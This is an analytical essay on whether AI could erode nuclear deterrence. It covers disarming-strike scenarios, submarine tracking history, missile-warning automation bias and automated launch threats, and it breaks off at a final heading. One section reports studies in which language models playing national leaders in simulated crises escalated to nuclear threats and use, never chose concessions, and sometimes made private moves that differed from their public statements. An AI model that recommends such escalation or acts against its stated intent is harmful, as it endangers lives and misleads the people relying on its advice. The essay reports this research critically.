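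Launching the hardware is another constraint. His $20 billion constellation has 100,000 interceptors of about a tonne each. Half of that pays for launches at $100 per kilogram, a price that assumes fully reusable rockets. At $1,600 per kilogram, his figure for today, the launches alone would cost $160 billion instead of $10 billion. The United States spends over $800 billion a year on defence, so it could afford this over several years. But reusable rockets don't depend on a lead in AI, and a rival might build them too. A rocket that lifted 100 tonnes at a time would also have to fly 1,000 times, or nearly once a day for three years.

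Pimpale allows three to five years for building an effective missile defence. His minimum of two years for the whole breakout therefore looks too short, unless the state had started building before it gained its lead. An early start is possible, since the United States already plans a constellation of radar satellites, with the first launch in 2028, and its Golden Dome missile defence project includes interceptors in space. Neither these plans nor their cost establishes whether the sensors and interceptors could do what his argument requires.

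### Whether the lead would last

The leading state would have to keep its costs well below its rival's throughout those two to five years. Pimpale puts the current American lead over China at about seven months and says it could easily reverse. He thinks slower progress would favour China because it has more industrial capacity for building chips and powering data centres. If the gap stayed at seven months, China would have the same engineering tools long before the United States could finish a constellation.

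He expects a wider gap for two reasons. First, AI that helps to improve AI would speed up the leader more than the follower. Second, leading companies have similar abilities today partly because researchers change jobs and take secrets with them, and governments could stop this once they treated AI as a matter of national security.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more sceptical. Observers generally rate AI companies' computer security at two or three on a five-level scale, where five means withstanding a determined attack by a powerful state. A rival with the skill to use a finished model could steal one, or it could train its own model on the leader's outputs. Catching up may also be easier than moving ahead, because each advance needs more data and computing power than the one before. They still regard the size of a future lead as an open question, since AI that found better ways to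 train itself could still pull away.

They also doubt that a small lead would be enough. Suppose AI progresses through numbered levels. A state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but have no decisive advantage over one at level 29. Pimpale agrees that a smaller lead makes domination harder, but he doesn't say how large a lead would be enough, so nobody can tell when the two-to-five-year period would begin.

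The argument is stronger for Russia than for China. Pimpale expects Russia to depend on freely available models that are several years behind the best, a lag that could be as long as the breakout itself. But even if Russia could not close the gap in AI, it could still respond with its large arsenal.

### Whether the build-up could be hidden

According to Pimpale, a surprise attack in peacetime would be the most technically feasible kind, because Russia and China then keep their mobile launchers in garrison and most of their submarines in port. But he also thinks the plan depends on missile defence, and he concedes that a state could hardly disguise a huge constellation of interceptors or large interceptor fields on the ground. A rival that saw these defences being built would have good reason to disperse its launchers, send its submarines to sea and keep both deployed. That would remove the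 conditions that made a surprise attack look feasible. Preparing the strike would also involve many people, and a single leak could ruin it.

Alternatively, the leader could build in the open and let its rival see that retaliation had become hopeless. The rival might then give way without a war. This avoids the problem of secrecy but gives the rival years to respond. Pimpale argues that the state with better AI would counter each response faster than its rival could produce the next one.

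*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the political scientist James Fearon's view that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome countermeasures such as covers that hide mobile launchers. Overcoming countermeasures is plausible where it takes only software, but less so where a state has to build and launch something. Fearon estimates that a government could put up basic covers within weeks or months, while the attacker might need a new type of satellite to see through them. The defender's task is also smaller, because it only has to save enough weapons to cause unacceptable damage.

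### What a threatened state could do

The simplest response is to build more weapons. Each new silo, submarine or mobile launcher would be another target for the attacker to find and destroy. The Soviet Union greatly enlarged its arsenal after the United States began developing missile defences, and Pimpale thinks this would work again in the short term. He expects it to fail later because the two sides would no longer face similar costs. Earlier arms races slowed when both sides found them too expensive, but a state with much better AI could afford to continue.

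A quicker response would be for the threatened state to raise its alert level by keeping more submarines at sea and more launchers on the move. This would make a disarming strike much harder and would not require advanced AI. But submarine patrols are expensive, and if the state also relied more on launch on warning, a false alarm would be more likely to start a war.

A treaty could limit satellites, interceptors or the computing power that each side uses for military research. The leader would have little reason to sign unless it got something in return, and Pimpale expects it to bargain based on the strength it would have in a few years. It might ask for natural resources, access to markets or even the weaker state's future claims in space. The weaker state would also have to trust the leader to keep its word. He suggests that the leader place advanced military technology in escrow, for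 release to the weaker state if the leader cheats. He also proposes AI inspectors that could examine secret sites and then have their memories erased.

These terms may be too pessimistic. The leader has reason to accept limits before the gap becomes large, because it could not test a disarming strike in advance and would face a frightened rival on high alert. Pimpale concludes that none of the responses is certain to work against a far superior opponent, but that they can delay a strike or make it much less likely while the gap is small.

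### Preventive action against the lead itself

A threatened state could also try to stop its rival from getting ahead in AI. Pimpale discusses options ranging from restricting chip supplies and sabotaging the training of new models to attacking data centres, which would probably start a war. He thinks several kinds of cyberattack together might delay the leader by some months. That would make little difference to a lead of several years, but it could eliminate a seven-month lead.

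Such measures help only if they come early. Running an AI model takes far less computing power than training it, so destroying data centres after the leader has trained its best systems would mainly prevent it from making better ones. A government would therefore have to act while the evidence of danger was still weak.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to explain why states might act early in an AI race even though nuclear rivals usually wait. For a nuclear first strike, it calculates how much a state must stand to gain before attacking is worthwhile:

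*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) ÷ *π*

*V* is the value of winning, *π* is the chance that the strike disarms the victim, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* is what the attacker gives up to carry out the attack. Suppose *I* is 1 and *D* is 100. If the strike has a 50% chance of success, winning must be worth at least 102 for an attack to be worthwhile. At 90% the figure falls to about 12, and at 99% to about 2. A secure second strike keeps *π* close to zero, so attacking is almost never worthwhile and waiting is safe. The paper assumes that the winner of the AI race dominates the loser completely and that the loser has no second strike, so waiting offers no protection.

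That assumption is the point in dispute. A state that falls behind in AI keeps its nuclear weapons unless the leading state can disarm it, and Winter-Levy's argument in the 80,000 Hours interview implies that those weapons protect it while it waits. The model therefore describes a government that already believes its deterrent is about to fail.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that such a government would start a war. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. Both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either attacking the other over research that looks harmless. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might do so again if it could see a rival's AI improving explosively.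 An AI race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

Others take the danger more seriously. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that a small early lead might compound into a much larger one, and that rival governments could accept the risk of nuclear escalation to protect their sovereignty. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, says that states that fear losing their deterrent will probably adopt high-risk strategies to preserve it. Dan Hendrycks and co-authors predicted in 2025 that rivals would hold each other back by threatening sabotage, which they called Mutually Assured AI Malfunction. Pimpale thinks such pressure could eventually give the leading country a reason to sign a treaty, since it might agree to slow down if its rival stopped the sabotage.

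Sabotage is a more likely first step than open war, because a government can deny it and call it off. It could also begin well before the mid-2030s, because a government could act merely out of fear that waiting for proof that AI can make interceptors ten times cheaper would leave it too late.

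## The view that retaliation will stay secure

In *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) suggest that a government resorting to sabotage out of fear for its deterrent would probably be misjudging its position. They expect nuclear states to keep a second-strike capability even if AI transforms the rest of military power. A disarming strike requires near-certainty of success, and the target has many cheap ways to create doubt. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, adds an argument about deception in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023).

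### Everything at once

An attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and silos at almost the same moment, because a strike on one kind of weapon warns the crews of the others. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so the attack could fail even if only one submarine escaped.

Knowing where every weapon is at a given moment is much harder than finding each one now and then. Suppose an enemy has six submarines at sea and 20 launchers in the field, and an attacker can track each of them 90% of the time. If the gaps in tracking are independent, the attacker knows where all six submarines are about 53% of the time, but where all 26 weapons are only about 6% of the time.

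An attacker that could choose when to strike might wait for one of those moments. In a crisis it would have less choice, and its enemy would probably have sent out more forces. With 12 submarines and 40 launchers out, the attacker would have complete coverage about 0.4% of the time.

The argument also depends on how much partial success is worth. Supporters of damage limitation say it might save cities. They also argue, as Winter-Levy notes, that American threats to escalate become more credible if a rival thinks the United States could limit the damage. On that view, AI could shift bargaining power without making a disarming strike possible.

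American planners have previously sought the ability to destroy part of an enemy's missile force. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) describes a 1980s programme to target Soviet mobile missiles. According to an official history, the goal was to be able to destroy at least 50% to 75% of them, and even the higher figure would have left a quarter.

### The contest between finding and hiding

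AI is well suited to parts of the search for mobile launchers and submarines. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and software could pick out the few places worth a closer look. But the defender can respond, often without advanced technology. It can cover roads with netting, build decoys, jam sensors and order crews to use their radios less. It can also play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Launchers can drive faster, too. On open ground, doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the area it could be in when a missile arrives, although roads and rough terrain would reduce this advantage.

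Decoys may protect launchers even against a very good detector. If a country hid 50 launchers among 450 decoys, software that recognised 95% of the launchers but mistook 5% of the decoys for real ones would flag about 70 vehicles and miss two or three launchers. To be sure of hitting every launcher, the attacker would have to target all 500 vehicles, which would take 1,000 warheads at two per vehicle.

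Karadeniz (2025), reviewing *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, reports that Geist believes the problem of reasoning under uncertainty puts total awareness out of reach. More computing power doesn't settle a question if the evidence fits two explanations equally well. Geist even argues that some search problems may be too hard for any computer, though Winter-Levy is not sure about going that far. Geist also describes "fog-of-war machines", systems that combine deepfakes, false signals and radar deception to mislead an enemy. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* explains that he expects AI to make this kind of deception more effective, which could help deterrence hold.

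Cheap decoys have limits, however. Long and Green point out that a large mobile missile usually travels with a command vehicle, a supply vehicle, a fuel tanker and guards, which may communicate by radio. Software that checks for the tanker and radio signals may therefore detect a dummy launcher that looks real on camera. AI is good at combining such clues, so convincing decoys may become more expensive. Attackers can also use deception, for example to hide their preparations.

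AI could also help the defender keep its command links working. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect governments to protect these networks with their own AI and to run several networks on different software and frequencies. Some command bunkers lie at least 700 metres underground, where even a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon might not destroy them, so better intelligence would not help an attacker. An intruder in a command network would need to stay undetected, and the intrusion, if discovered, could look like the start of an attack. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten command systems, and it remains unclear whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

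### A strike that nobody can rehearse

A disarming strike that would work might still look too risky to carry out, because the attacker could not test the complete strike even once. An engineer needs about 300 successful tests in a row to be 95% confident that a system fails less than 1% of the time.

An attacker could test parts of its plan in advance. A navy can practise following submarines, and a cyber unit can try its software on a copy of the enemy's network. But the copy is only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of the real network, which is secret. Peacetime practice also can't show how the enemy would respond to an attack, or which countermeasures it had kept in reserve.

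Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100% certainty. The president would have to believe that the system had overcome every countermeasure, including any that American intelligence had never encountered, and then launch hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons based on that belief.

American leaders did not attack the Soviet Union even when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to their reluctance to start another war or be seen as the aggressor. Long and Green describe a more troubling case, in which President John F. Kennedy ordered a plan for a first strike after satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had no operational missile force. He never used the plan, even when satellites showed during the Cuban missile crisis that Soviet forces were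 at low readiness. His restraint supports the argument about confidence, but the fact that he ordered the plan shows that leaders do take such options seriously.

### When the US Navy followed Soviet submarines

The best historical test of this view began in the 1960s, when the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines. Their missiles had a short range, so submarines based in the western Soviet Union had to enter the Atlantic through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. The US Navy listened for them with a network of seabed microphones called SOSUS.

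The microphones relied on the way sound travels in deep water. Sound slows as the water gets colder with depth, then speeds up again as the pressure rises. This bends sound waves back towards the slowest layer, where they can travel hundreds of miles with little loss. SOSUS gave only a rough position, but American submarines and aircraft could use it to decide where to search. A submarine could then follow its target, sometimes for an entire patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with the Soviet submarines they were following.

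The Navy also used older methods to do some of what analysts now expect from AI. *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* (Ford and Rosenberg, 2005) describes a worldwide system that, from 1972, combined acoustic, radio and photographic intelligence. The system helped give commanders an unprecedented picture of where Soviet vessels were.

According to a history excerpted in *Shadowing Soviet subs during the cold war* (2015), this success depended on Soviet submarines being noisy and patrolling in open seas, and on the Soviets not realising how often the Americans followed them. These conditions did not last. In the 1970s the Soviet Union introduced the Delta class, whose longer-range missiles could reach the United States from waters near home. Soviet forces could protect the submarines in these "bastions", where the water was too shallow for SOSUS to detect them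 from far away. The Soviets also learned about American operations from a spy ring inside the US Navy. By 1982, American intelligence agencies had concluded that protecting missile submarines was the Soviet Navy's highest priority.

American admirals were slow to recognise the change. Analysts at CNA, a research organisation that advises the Navy, had worked out the bastion strategy from Soviet writings, but one admiral reportedly ridiculed the idea. Secret intercepts later proved the analysts right. The Navy then planned to hunt Soviet submarines in the bastions. Ships would tow sensitive sonar closer to Soviet waters, and American submarines would pick up the Soviet ones as they left port. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, believed the United States could still do serious damage to the Soviet submarine force at very short notice.

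No strike followed, and Winter-Levy thinks the American advantage was never large enough for a disarming one. Finding the submarines would have solved only part of the problem, because the Soviet Union had also built many more silos, hardened them and cut the time it needed to launch in a crisis from hours to minutes. Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike could have worked. Much of the evidence is still secret, and Ross (2015), in *ISSF Article Review 41*, notes how often Long and Green use words such as "likely" and "could have". The episode is also a poor guide to what a leader would do with a complete disarming capability, because there is no clear evidence that any leader had one.

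Long and Green draw the less comforting lesson that experts repeatedly underestimate how well a country can find its enemy's nuclear forces. In the 1950s most analysts at RAND thought that the United States could not find enough Soviet bases to target them. But American intelligence had questioned more than 300,000 people returning from the Soviet Union, and satellites later photographed the whole country. Andrew Marshall, a RAND analyst who knew about some of this work, complained in 1960 that his colleagues looked like "babes in the woods". Expert confidence that submarines or launchers will stay hidden therefore deserves some caution. However, the Soviet Union did adapt, and it survived a long period of vulnerability without being attacked.

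### If progress outruns adaptation

That adaptation took years. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast AI progress could leave a rival with much less time, especially if AI began to automate AI research. The outcome depends on whether the leading state can turn new AI into a military advantage faster than its rival can respond.

Suppose an attacker takes 12 months to put a new method of analysing intelligence into use, and its rival needs six months to respond after learning of it. If the rival learns of the method after three months, it will be ready in month nine, before the threat arrives. If it learns only after 18 months, it will be vulnerable for a year, from month 12 to month 24.

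Software that uses existing data to locate weapons is therefore more likely to open such a window than the satellites and interceptors in Pimpale's scenario, which rivals could see being built.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani reply that armed forces seldom adopt technology as fast as engineers develop it, because they have to test it, change their plans and train people to use it. A short window leaves an attacker little time to do this and become confident enough to strike. But bureaucracy can slow the defender too. Dispersing launchers may take much less time than building quieter submarines, so countries that already have simple countermeasures ready would be safest.

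Some leaders may also act on less certainty than the argument requires. Automation bias could lead them to put too much trust in a machine's assessments made with high confidence, particularly if their advisers already relied on it. Winter-Levy answers that leaders should find the nuclear risk more vivid, because everyone knows what nuclear war would look like, whereas the consequences of losing an AI race are much vaguer.

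This reply is more convincing in peacetime than in a crisis. A leader who believes an attack with 500 warheads is coming may prefer to strike first if that would reduce the number to 50, even though 50 would normally be unacceptable. Long and Green warn that better intelligence about an enemy's weapons could put both sides under pressure to strike first. The attacker would only need to believe that war was coming and that waiting would be worse, even if its strike could not reliably disarm the enemy.

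### Fear without a disarming strike

Deterrence can also become more dangerous if a state wrongly believes that its weapons are vulnerable. Geist argues that AI could greatly affect strategic stability even if retaliatory forces can still survive an attack. Long and Green explain that a rival's heavy spending on finding nuclear weapons could itself cause alarm, because leaders may wonder whether the rival thinks a first strike could work.

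Many of the steps that protect a deterrent could also make an accidental war more likely. Launchers that move faster have more accidents. Crews that use their radios less are harder to control, and giving them authority to fire makes an unauthorised launch more likely. Winter-Levy and Lalwani worry especially about countries with fewer resources and less experience of managing nuclear weapons, such as India and Pakistan.

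Winter-Levy and Lalwani give no date for when deterrence might fail, but their argument implies that there will be no capability tipping point before about 2036 unless AI progress outruns adaptation. Two forecasts about submarines support this. Tom Stefanick expects submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years, and Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, considers a threat to them highly unlikely in the coming decades. But the argument doesn't rule out an earlier belief tipping point, since leaders could raise alert levels or delegate launch authority at any time if they feared a rival was close to a breakthrough.

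## The view that the danger comes first through warning and human judgement

Some analysts think AI will endanger deterrence first through its effects on warning and human judgement. Without making any weapon easier to find, software could change what leaders see, how long they have to judge it and which responses their advisers offer. Even a government whose submarines are perfectly safe can start a nuclear war if it wrongly concludes that missiles are on their way.

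In September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, indicated that American missiles were on their way. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, had to decide what to tell his superiors. Oko showed only a few missiles, and he thought a real American attack would involve far more. He reported a malfunction, and he was right. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had set off the sensors.

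Petrov's superiors and the Soviet leadership would still have had to order a launch, so nobody knows how close the alarm came to causing a war. Oko also used no machine learning. But Petrov relied on an idea of how an American attack would look, which the sensors could not supply. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, worries in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that next time nobody may question a false alarm. A government that trusted its software might cut the number of watch officers, or the officer on duty might assume that the machine was right.

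### From sensor to leader

Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and ground radars pick up the missiles later in flight. Watch officers compare the readings and decide whether to raise the alarm. Commanders and advisers then brief the leader, who chooses a response, and the command network carries the order to the crews.

| Stage | Position of AI in late 2026 | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
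| Detecting a launch | Older automation is long established; machine learning is a plausible addition | Too few real examples to learn from |
| Judging the warning | People decide, but software could sort the evidence for them | Officers accept a wrong output |
| Preparing options | Armed forces use AI for this in conventional war; it could influence nuclear advice | Narrow or inconsistent advice |
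| Deciding | Most nuclear states promise that people will decide | Outsiders can't check the promise |
| Sending the order | Partly automatic since the Cold War | Malfunction or intrusion |

Governments keep the details secret, so outsiders can't confirm SIPRI's assumption that AI mostly does supporting work.

Machine learning is good at recognising patterns, so it could help detect a nuclear attack. But an algorithm learns from examples, and because there are no recordings of large nuclear attacks, developers would have to train it partly on simulated ones. If the simulation left out something about real attacks, or about harmless events that resemble them, the algorithm could fail in ways its designers had not foreseen. An enemy might also try to deceive it.

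But faster detection could make a leader's decision safer. If detecting and assessing an attack took ten minutes of a missile's 30-minute flight and sending the order took five, the leader would have at most 15 minutes to decide. Software that halved the time for detection and assessment would add another five. Horowitz thinks the extra time could allow more deliberate thinking and reduce the pressure to respond to a false alarm. This benefit depends on governments leaving the extra time for the leader, and they could instead use faster warning as a reason to rely more on launch on warning.

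The last stage has been partly automatic for decades. In the United States, a person had to activate the Emergency Action Message system, which then delivered the launch order to commanders automatically. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes a Soviet system, Perimeter, that went further. Once someone had switched it on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it gave launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. On this account a person still made the final decision, although experts disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

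### How much an alarm tells a leader

How far a warning can be trusted depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm went off. A system might detect 99% of real attacks and give a false alarm on one day in 10,000. In calm times, when the chance of an attack on a given day might be one in a million, only about 1% of its alarms would be real. In a severe crisis, when the chance might be one in 1,000, about 91% would be real.

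If engineers made false alarms ten times rarer, these figures would rise to 9% and 99%, so more than nine in ten peacetime alarms would still be false.

The sensors could show the same thing in both situations. The difference is a political judgement about whether the enemy is likely to attack, which satellite data cannot replace. A leader who greatly overestimates the danger will therefore treat a false alarm as almost certainly real. In this way, losing inspections and regular contact between governments could make warning systems more dangerous, even if the systems improve.

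Better software can also weaken the human check on it. If a watch officer came to trust the software and caught only five false alarms in ten instead of nine, five times as many would get through. The software would then have to produce a fifth as many false alarms to keep the overall risk the same. A review cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when a system was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

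### Faster wars and doubtful networks

AI can also put pressure on nuclear decisions from outside the nuclear system. The American military's Maven Smart System combines data from many sensors and helps identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in an American army corps used it to match the performance of a targeting unit from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. In the American and Israeli war against Iran, US commanders reportedly used Maven to get information in minutes that had once taken hours or days.

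A government facing such an opponent might fear losing its leaders or its command links before it had time to think about nuclear weapons. It could respond by adopting launch on warning or by authorising commanders in advance to fire. Some countries also use the same networks for conventional and nuclear forces. An enemy that attacked such a network to win a conventional battle could also damage nuclear command, and the victim might not know which effect the enemy intended.

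Horowitz replies that nuclear war plans already assume that a conventional war has gone badly and that time is short, so a quick defeat would not necessarily undermine deterrence. That is reassuring if planners have allowed for the speed of the next war. A plan based on several days of fighting may be of little use if the front collapses in a few hours.

Cyber interference adds another source of doubt. An intruder might put false information into a warning system, or a government that discovered an intrusion might stop believing true information. When a machine-learning system makes an error, it may also be hard to tell whether the cause was tampering, poor training data or unfamiliar conditions. Disconnecting a system from the internet does not remove the risk.

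Schwartz and Horowitz cite a 2023 wargame study in which some groups of players had a cyber exploit, a means of breaking into an opponent's systems. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of those groups launched a nuclear attack. This shows that players were willing to combine the two kinds of weapon, but not, by itself, that the exploit caused the attacks.

### Whether people trust machines too much

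Automation bias can lead people to miss a problem because the software gave no alert, or to follow bad advice even when they have the evidence to reject it. In 2003, errors of this general kind contributed to two accidents involving American Patriot missile batteries, which killed three people. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) describe a chain of machine and human failures that began with an automated identification error, in units that normally favoured the automatic settings.

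Kahn and colleagues tested whether military training reduces the problem. In May 2025 they gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, the same task that Horowitz and Kahn had given members of the public in nine countries in 2022. They compared the cadets with 702 of the earlier participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look at an aircraft, and had to decide from the shape of its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from what they believed was either an AI system or a human analyst, and they could change their answer.

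The researchers counted it as automation bias when someone followed wrong AI advice in an easier round, where all the features needed to check the answer were at least partly visible. This happened in 9% of the trials analysed for the public comparison group, and cadets were less prone to it. Cadets also paid more attention to how well developers had tested the adviser. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that it had undergone extensive testing as when told that testing was still under way. This information made little difference to the public.

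This is encouraging evidence about training, but the two groups also differed in other ways. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public, barely better than guessing. People who can't do a task have good reason to accept advice, so the cadets' skill at recognising aircraft may explain part of the difference. The cadets also took the test three years later, after AI tools had become much more familiar. And identifying an aircraft in ten seconds, with no consequences for a mistake, is very different from judging a missile warning.

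Trusting machines too little can be just as deadly as trusting them too much. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Simply training officers to distrust machines would therefore not solve the problem.

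### Language models in simulated crises

Large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, pose a different problem because they can recommend what to do. Two studies from 2026 tested how these models handle nuclear crises.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in all. On every turn, both sides simultaneously chose a public statement of what they would do and a private action, which did not have to match the statement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced an action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the side that had the accident knew.

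Both sides made nuclear threats or similar signals in 95% of the games. That figure covers alerts, posturing and demonstrations, not the use of weapons. Claude reached or passed the level of tactical nuclear use in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Since the higher levels include threats of a strategic strike, these figures may overstate how often the models fired a weapon. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the accident rule escalated its already extreme actions.

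No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved making concessions. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats or attacks whose results Payne could follow.

Time pressure seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne notes that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so he can't fully separate its effect from that of the scenario's story. The sample is also small. Each model appeared 14 times, counting a game against a copy of itself as two appearances, so a single game could change its percentages by seven points.

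The second study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), used separate questions instead of games. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about whether to escalate a crisis. They varied which country the model was advising and added different framing sentences, then put every version to eight models five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force.

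The models chose one of the two nuclear options in 8% to 23% of these answers, and almost all of those choices were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it.

The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not others. An adviser would have to ask the same question repeatedly to see this disagreement, and even that would not show which answer was right. Consistency does not guarantee restraint either, since the most consistent model, Gemini, also chose nuclear use most often.

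The models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31% of cases on average) than when advising the United States (about 10%). This may partly reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine, and the study can't show whether it amounts to bias. Adding sentences that described a threat to national survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike significantly increased the rate of nuclear choices for three of the eight models, by up to 8.3 percentage points.

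The two studies give very different impressions of how readily models use nuclear weapons, partly because a game offers many chances to use them. A model with a 2% chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn would do so at least once in about 28% of games lasting 16 turns, roughly the average in Payne's tournament. His figures are still two to three times higher than 28%. The games also had an opponent who could escalate, territory to lose and a winner at the end. The instructions portrayed one of the leaders as unpredictable, so some of the aggression may have come from a model playing its assigned role.

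### What the simulations say about real command systems

Neither study tested anything resembling a real command system. In the experiments, no officer could question the models' advice, no ally could call, and the models faced no consequences if a city was destroyed. Governments have not said they would let a language model take the place of a president.

Multiple-choice questions also leave out other sensible responses, such as asking for more information or contacting the enemy privately. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, the models chose it 19% of the time, although reviewers could match most of the models' proposals to one of the original options. The study also has no human answers for comparison. In an earlier wargame about a conflict between the United States and China, which had no nuclear options, models could be more aggressive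 than national security experts. That suggests a real difference between models and experts, but doesn't show how large it would be in a nuclear crisis.

Jensen and colleagues add that their findings apply only to the versions they tested. A government system with its own instructions, documents and software tools could behave better or worse. Officials therefore can't use the experiments to estimate how likely AI is to cause a nuclear war. But the results give them a strong reason not to rely on a single answer from a model, or on tests in a single setting, because GPT-5.2 would have looked cautious if tested only in games without deadlines.

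### Threats that leave the decision to a machine

The main worry so far has been that people might lose control gradually, but a government might also give up control on purpose. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. A leader who handed the decision to a machine could claim to have no choice. Strategists compare this to a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it.

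Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether such a threat would work. They asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Russia first gave a vague warning against using missiles or strike aircraft to defend it. Participants then read a version in which Russia explicitly threatened nuclear attack. Some read that people would control the launch, and others that an AI system would launch automatically if NATO used those weapons. The first study had 800 members of the public, and the second had about 1,060. In a third, 117 Members of Parliament read both versions of the explicit threat.

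In the first study, the public's average estimate of the chance that Russia would carry out its threat was 12.3 percentage points higher when the system was automatic. The share who strongly opposed crossing Russia's line rose from 10.9% to 20%. In the second study, the researchers removed a sentence stating that a computer would make the final decision. The automatic threat was still more believable, but it no longer had a statistically significant effect on willingness to defy Russia.

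MPs reacted differently. They put the chance of a Russian nuclear attack at 39.1% under the automatic threat and 38.5% under the human one, a difference too small to be meaningful. But the share willing to cross Russia's line was about nine percentage points lower when the threat was automatic, or about ten people in a group of 117. The MPs' average answer changed by only 0.18 points on a seven-point scale.

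These effects are in percentage points, so if support for resisting Russia were 50%, a fall of nine points would reduce it to 41%. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call the effects "meaningful but modest" in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, a summary of the research. They suggest that MPs may have felt less certain about how an automatic system would behave, and backed down to avoid the risk even though their best estimate of the risk had not changed.

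Participants in the scenario also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on, which removed one of the biggest obstacles to such a threat. A real government would struggle to prove this, because it would not want to show its software to an enemy and would have an incentive to bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz think most leaders are unlikely to automate nuclear launch, though one who was losing a war might be tempted. Even a false claim of automation could be dangerous if the other side raised its alert level in response.

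### How trust may change over time

Whether AI makes warning systems safer depends partly on when governments adopt it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz describes three stages in people's trust in a new technology. At first people expect more from the technology than it can do, and automation bias is most dangerous at this stage. After disappointments or accidents, they may trust it too little even as it improves. With enough experience, their expectations come to match its performance, which he calls calibration.

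The mistakes differ from stage to stage. An overconfident officer might believe a false alarm because the software classifies it as real. A few years later, an officer who no longer trusts such systems might ignore software that correctly classifies an alarm as false. Horowitz compares the second stage to the American Civil War, when leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loading and repeating ones that already worked well. He thinks a little excess distrust might be useful in missile warning because it would make officers check the result.

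Horowitz and Kahn found a related pattern in the aircraft task among 9,000 adults. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little more were most likely to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most. This supports giving officers thorough training, since a short introduction could leave them overconfident. But the study compared different people at one time, so it does not show that armed forces will pass through the three stages in order.

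Calibration also needs feedback. A driver who uses a navigation app every day soon learns where it goes wrong. Missile-warning crews can learn from test launches, exercises and false alarms, but they have never seen the large attack that matters most. If developers keep replacing the software, crews may have to start again before they understand the previous version. Horowitz gives no dates for his stages, and nuclear forces could remain in the first one for a long time.

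### Caution, promises and law

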